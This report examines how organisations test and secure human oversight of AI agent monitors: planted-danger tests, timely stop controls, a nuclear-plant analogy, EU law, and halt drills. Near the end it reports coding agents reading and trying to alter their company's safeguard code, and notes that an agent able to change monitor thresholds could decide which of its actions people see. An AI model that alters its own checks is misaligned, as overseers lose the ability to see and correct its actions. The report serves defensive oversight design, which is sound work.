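The experts may miss the same errors as the monitor, so they need evidence beyond the command's text, such as a record of which files it changed or a conversation with the files' owners. They should also grade the actions without knowing the monitor's verdict or the person's.

A high *q* in this test shows that people can catch the monitor's misses when they don't know its verdict, but not that they will catch them when they do know it. Reviewing cases after the fact also does not increase reach.

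Regular review of cases that the machine has passed can be worthwhile. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in the US food-assistance programme. When people reviewed only flagged cases, the number of jurisdictions that met their target fell from 21 to 17 if the AI caught 60% of the errors it could detect instead of 100%. When people also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, the number fell from 27 to 25. The simulation assumed how well people correct errors, so it supports the review design but doesn't measure the reviewers' skill.

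### Changing the verdict on the screen

An organisation can test whether the monitor's verdict influences people by showing reviewers the same action with different verdicts. One group sees that the monitor allowed the action, another sees that the monitor flagged it, and a third sees no verdict. If the organisation assigns reviewers to the groups at random, any difference between the groups' decisions beyond chance is due to the verdict. The fault in Allegheny County was an accidental version of this test, without the random assignment.

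The test has to run in a copy of the real system, so that approving a dangerous action does no harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it unethical to run such an experiment on real reports of child abuse. Developers working on a copy of their own project would know the code but have less at stake than usual.

A reviewer should take some account of a monitor that is usually right, so a difference between the groups isn't automatically a fault. To interpret the difference, the organisation should include harmless actions as well as dangerous ones in the test, then calculate *d′* (how well people distinguish the two) and *c* (how much evidence they need before stopping an action) for each group. If people who see "allowed" have the same *d′* but a higher *c*, they are still examining the action but want stronger evidence before they stop it. If their *d′* falls towards zero, they have probably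 stopped examining it.

Too many false verdicts will spoil the test, because people will notice that the monitor has become unreliable and stop trusting it. If one verdict in 50 is false, 90 false verdicts require 4,500 cases. The organisation also has to tell participants afterwards which verdicts it changed, or they may go back to work with the wrong idea of what the monitor can do.

A gentler alternative is to hide the monitor's actual verdict until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Ghanem recommends this as a way of working, as do Mitchell and colleagues, and it also produces data on every case. Ghanem predicts that people's errors will overlap more with the machine's if they see its verdict first, and states that the prediction fails if the order makes no difference. No one has yet tested this prediction on people who review the actions of AI agents.

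### Working without the monitor

Testing people without the monitor shows what they can do alone. In Skitka's first experiment, the students without the computer aid noticed nearly all of the events that the aid failed to announce. Without that group, the experimenters might have concluded that the gauges were too hard to read. Ghanem proposes regularly measuring what share of planted faults people catch unaided, partly to find out whether they are keeping their skills.

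Hiding the monitor's output from the reviewer is a safer way to test independent judgement than turning the monitor off. The reviewer decides on each action without help, and the monitor then blocks any approved action that it detects as dangerous. The test still needs planted dangerous actions, because a few days of ordinary work may not include any.

The two periods can differ in more than the monitor. People who know the monitor is off may watch more closely than they could for months. If the monitor normally handles most prompts, they will also face many more without it, and fatigue could make them look less skilled than they are. Giving them the same number of cases in both periods avoids this. Half the reviewers should start with the monitor and half without it, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. With 90 planted dangers in each period, the organisation could detect a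 fall in *q* from 50% to 30%.

### Finding the cause of a low catch rate

Suppose developers catch 10% of the planted dangers when they know the monitor allowed those actions. If they catch 60% when the verdict is hidden, seeing the verdict is making them miss dangers, and recording their own judgement first should help. If they still catch only 10%, hiding the verdict won't help.

According to Gaube and colleagues, a person can recognise a problem only if the relevant information is available, they notice it, and they interpret it correctly. For the deleted branches, the organisation could therefore start by checking whether the owners' names were on the screen. If they weren't, it could add them and repeat the test with new cases. A rise in *q* from 10% to 60% would mean that the developers already had the skill but lacked the information.

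If the names were already there, the organisation could ask developers afterwards who owned the branches. Those who don't know probably never looked, which points to fatigue or a badly designed prompt. Developers who knew but approved the deletion anyway may not have realised it would affect their colleagues, and training might help them. If *q* stays near *f* after all of this, the organisation should stop counting these developers as a check on the monitor.

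## Whether a human order to stop takes effect

A developer who correctly judges that a command is dangerous can stop it only if they learn of it before it does damage and have a control that works even if the monitor classifies the command as safe. They also need the authority to use that control without risking punishment, and the system needs a safe state to stop in. An organisation with excellent reviewers can fail to meet any of these requirements.

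### Notice in time

Suppose an agent takes ten actions a minute for an hour, and a person reviews its work 30 minutes after it finishes. By then the agent has completed all 600 actions, so the reviewer can't stop any of them. The reviewer may still be able to prevent some of the harm, because harm can come later than the action that causes it:

| Minute | What the agent did | What the reviewer can do at minute 90 |
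|---|---|---|
| 5 | Deleted colleagues' branches from the shared server | Repair the harm, if somebody has copies |
| 20 | Posted a customer file on a public web page | Take the page down, but not recall copies people made in the past 70 minutes |
| 40 | Scheduled a faulty update for midnight | Prevent the harm by cancelling the update |
| 55 | Gave a contractor access to payroll data | Prevent the harm by removing the access, if the contractor hasn't used it |
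| 58 | Emailed the wrong price to 300 customers | Send a correction |

The reviewer can veto the midnight update and perhaps the contractor's access, but can only clean up after the other actions. IT Brief Australia reported a similar interval for OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents, in which a model reviewed each session within 30 minutes after it ended.

Reviewing sooner reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Someone watching the session who takes 30 seconds to notice a problem and interrupt will let about five more actions through, and someone who responds to an alert within five minutes will let 50 through. With an agent this fast, harm can be prevented in the meantime only if the dangerous action itself waits for a person's answer.

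An organisation can also delay the harm instead of hurrying the reviewer. If the server keeps deleted branches for a day, the reviewer at minute 90 can restore them all. If the mail system holds the agent's messages for two hours, the reviewer can cancel the email with the wrong price. The hold puts a late review at level 6 on the scale of automation, where a person has a limited time to object. But the emails still go out if the reviewer is ill, and an agent that answers customers in a live chat can't wait two hours to reply.

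The EDPS also points out that when reviewers check only a sample of automated decisions after the event, people whose cases are not in the sample have no immediate way to get a remedy.

### A control that works without the monitor's consent

The control a person needs depends on what the system does. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a factory robot might need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that recommends university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its output and report the problem. Disregarding an agent does not stop it, because it acts whether or not anyone takes its advice.

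People overseeing a machine need to be able to stop it as well as notice its errors. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that adjusted the aircraft's stabiliser and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. According to the EDPS, pilots had too little information and training on the system, and hesitated or struggled to override it in an emergency. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

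Codex and Claude Code both let a user who is watching interrupt the agent without asking the monitor, which is enough for most ordinary mistakes. But the interrupt key works only if the agent's own program responds, and it may not stop a script the agent has already started on another machine. Cancelling the agent's login at the shared server is more dependable, because the server then rejects the agent's commands whatever the agent or monitor does. This works best if the agent has its own login, because cancelling a login borrowed from the developer also locks the developer out, which is a good reason to hesitate.

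### How nuclear plants separate the two

A nuclear power plant has a protection system that shuts the reactor down if conditions such as pressure or temperature pass set limits. Operators can also order a shutdown by hand from the control room. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (1973) advised that a manual shutdown should depend on as little equipment as possible.

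Its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), later updated the guide for plants with digital controls. The draft for public comment, the NRC's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), explains the design in some detail. (It did not represent the agency's final position. The NRC (2010) announced the final revision in June of that year.)

The draft recommends that the automatic and manual routes share as little equipment as possible, preferably only the devices that carry out the shutdown and the equipment they act on. No single failure in either route, or in the parts they share, should prevent the shutdown. In a plant with a digital protection system, the manual controls should connect downstream of the computers' outputs. An operator's order then reaches the equipment without passing through the software, so it works even if the software wrongly classifies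 the reactor's condition as safe.

Some arithmetic shows why the shared parts matter so much. Suppose the automatic route fails one time in 100 when the plant needs it, the manual route fails one time in ten, and the two share nothing and fail independently. Both then fail one time in 1,000. Now suppose that both also need a shared part that fails one time in 200:

chance of no shutdown = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006

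The plant now fails to shut down about six times in 1,000. The shared part accounts for five of those six failures, so even operators who never made a mistake could not bring the figure below five in 1,000.

In a design where people act only on cases the monitor refers, the monitor's ability to detect danger is a shared part. The human route can't begin until the monitor has noticed something:

| | Reactor | Referral-only design |
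|---|---|---|
| How the person learns of a danger | From separate displays as well as automatic alarms | From the monitor's referral |
| What the person's order passes through | Ideally only the final shutdown equipment | Often the monitor's own review queue |
| If the automatic system misses the danger | The person can still see it and shut down | Nobody asks the person |

The separate displays are as important as the separate button. The draft cites an NRC position that operators should have both independent displays and independent controls. The railway supervisor lacks independent displays.

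The reactor example is compatible with automatic stops. Under the draft, a designer can leave a protective action to people alone if they would have enough time to analyse the problem and respond, normally 30 minutes unless the designer can justify less. An agent taking ten actions a minute would take 300 in that time, so a monitor has to be able to stop fast-moving harm by itself. In the nuclear design, though, the automatic system can shut the reactor down without the operator's agreement but cannot keep it running against the operator's order. A monitor that blocks actions fits this model, but one whose approval replaces a person's chance to object does not.

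Agents are harder to supervise than reactors in one respect. Engineers know which pressures and temperatures are dangerous in a reactor, so an operator can use an independent gauge to recognize danger. But an agent's command to delete old branches looks the same whether the branches are abandoned or in daily use. A separate display for an agent would therefore have to show facts such as who owns each branch, and somebody has to work out in advance which facts to show.

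### Authority without penalty

Clerks in Polish job centres could change the computer's result on their screens. But the EDPS notes that some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, which left the clerks in those offices without the authority to use the control.

Managers can have much the same effect without a ban. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy. An engineering team that judges developers by how much their agents produce gives them a similar but weaker incentive.

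Staff may also follow their employer's interests even when they have not been given a target. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implicit.

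Stops that turn out to be unnecessary are the hardest to protect. Suppose a company tells its staff to halt an agent whenever there is at least a 10% chance of serious harm. In borderline cases, someone who follows this rule perfectly will stop a harmless action nine times out of ten. If a manager treats those nine stops as mistakes, staff will learn to wait until they are nearly certain, and by then the agent may have finished. The company has to judge each stop by what the person knew when they ordered it.

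### A safe state to stop in

Stopping an agent halfway through a job can do more damage than letting it finish. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each batch from the old one after copying it. If someone stops it at the midpoint, each database holds 5,000 records and neither can serve all the customers. A person who knows this will be reluctant to stop the agent even when something looks wrong, so the lack of a safe stopping point weakens the veto.

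A better plan is to copy all the records, check the copies, and then delete the originals. The agent can then stop at any time during the copying without losing anything. Where the work allows it, developers can also group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do.

Under the NRC's draft, a shutdown should run to completion once it begins, and operators need manual controls to keep the plant safe afterwards. They can deliberately interrupt the sequence when procedure directs it, for instance after verifying that the shutdown was a false alarm. For an agent, this suggests two separate controls. One would pause the agent after its current step, which suits most cases. The other would stop it immediately, for cases where the current step is itself dangerous.

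Stopping the agent may not stop what it has started. It may have scheduled jobs for later, launched scripts on other machines or given work to other agents. An order to stop has to reach those too, which requires a list of everything the agent has started.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act covers some of this for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, education and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that human overseers be aware of automation bias, be able to override an output, and have a stop control that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the details will vary with the system.

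The article sets no deadline for the stop to take effect and doesn't require the control to be separate from an automated monitor. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article expressly protects a person who orders a stop that proves unnecessary.

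These duties do not yet apply. An amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement partly to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. It also softens a general duty on AI training, so that organisations must take measures to support their staff's learning about AI rather than ensure that staff understand it well enough.

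A programming agent doing ordinary software work probably isn't a high-risk system, so even after 2027, Article 14 is unlikely to help colleagues whose branches the agent deletes.

Data protection law differs in that its restrictions depend on whether a person really took part in a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing them a loan. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) notes that European data protection regulators expect human involvement to be meaningful and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. An employer can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve".

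British law now has the same idea in the statute itself. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a significant decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The UK permits such decisions more widely than the EU, but organisations must tell the people affected and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. The ICO applied similar reasoning to the hiring managers who rejected low-scoring applicants after barely a glance.

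A right to human intervention usually helps only after the decision, as with the reviewer at minute 90. A rejected job applicant may have their application reviewed again, but by then the employer may have filled the post.

### Duties that a person can meet on paper

Someone who never stops anything could appear to satisfy most of these rules:

| Duty | What an organisation could show |
|---|---|
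| Awareness of automation bias | A certificate from a training course |
| Power to override | A sentence in a job description |
| Stop control | A button that worked when the supplier tested it |
| Competence, training and authority | Qualifications and an organisational chart |
| Meaningful involvement in a decision | A log with a person's name beside each approval |

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that assume an organisational chart is enough evidence. A training certificate is also weak evidence, because explaining automation bias to participants in Skitka's experiment didn't help them notice events when the computer didn't alert them.

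The last row is the hardest to satisfy with documents alone, because the legal test concerns what the person did. A regulator could compare the log with how long each approval took and what was on the screen. A working stop control is also fairly hard to fake if the regulator asks to see the system halt safely during real work.

Article 14 has one stricter rule, for systems that identify people remotely from data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The action is therefore blocked if an overseer does nothing, whereas a system with only a stop button would go ahead. But two people who confirm every match would still formally comply, and EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities where the requirement would be disproportionate.

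A legal minimum number of stops would have the same flaw as a target override rate. But Article 14 begins by requiring that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and a regulator could reasonably read that word as requiring proof. How strictly regulators will read it remains uncertain while the duty is postponed.

### Timed halt drills

DLA Piper recommends asking who has authority to pause a system and how quickly they can do it. An organisation can answer with a drill. Someone runs an agent on a harmless task in a copy of the real system, has it take a step that is clearly forbidden, and times what follows. The results might look like this for an agent that takes ten actions a minute:

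| Stage | Time | Actions taken meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The alert reaches the person on duty | 1 minute | 10 |
| The person opens it | 8 minutes | 80 |
| The person decides and orders a stop | 2 minutes | 20 |
| The agent's last action takes effect | 30 seconds | 5 |
| Total | 11.5 minutes | 115 |

Getting somebody to open the alert within a minute would prevent 70 of these 115 actions, while a faster stop button would prevent at most five.

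In some drills, the monitor should show no problem, and the person on duty should learn of the danger from a colleague's phone call. If the stop works only when the monitor has raised an alarm, the organisation has tested the wrong route. It should also run drills at night and when the usual person is away, and check afterwards for half-finished changes and jobs still running.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a human order to stop will take effect. If the order works in 20 drills out of 20, the organisation can conclude only that it probably works more than about 86% of the time under those conditions.

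### Records of contested stops

A stop is contested when a person orders it even though the monitor has allowed the action. The record for the old branches might show that the monitor allowed the deletion at 14:02, a colleague called at 14:03, the developer ordered a stop at 14:04, and the agent halted 20 seconds later, after deleting three of twelve branches. It should also show whether anyone reversed the order. If a manager restarted the agent at 14:10 without talking to the colleague, the developer's veto lasted six minutes.

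Organisations should count the stops that people asked for but didn't get. These rarely appear in the system's log, so an auditor has to look for them in messages and incident reports. A year without such cases could mean that the monitor missed nothing, that people failed to recognise what it missed, or that they had given up objecting. Tests with planted dangers can help distinguish between these explanations.

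An auditor should then find out what happened to the people who ordered the stops. Their appraisals, bonuses and later assignments are more informative than a no-retaliation policy, especially for those whose stops turned out to be unnecessary. If there are too few such people for a statistical comparison, the auditor will learn more by interviewing them in private. The auditor should also interview people who considered ordering a stop and decided against it.

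### Who can change the thresholds

A manager can shrink the human veto without changing anyone's right to stop an agent. Suppose a monitor gives each action a risk score from 0 to 1 and refers everything above 0.5 to a person. Of 1,000 actions a day, 80 score above 0.5 and 12 score above 0.8. If the manager raises the threshold to 0.8 and leaves the person's job description the same, the person no longer sees 68 of those actions each day.

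The organisation should therefore keep a log of who changed each threshold and why, with the number of cases referred before and after. One person should be able to make the monitor stricter immediately, since the main drawback is some extra delay. Making it more lenient should require agreement from someone outside the team that benefits from fewer interruptions.

The agent's permissions also need checking. IT Brief Australia reports that coding agents inside an AI company can sometimes read the code behind the company's safeguards and try to alter it. If the agent's login allows it to change the threshold, it can decide which of its actions a person sees.
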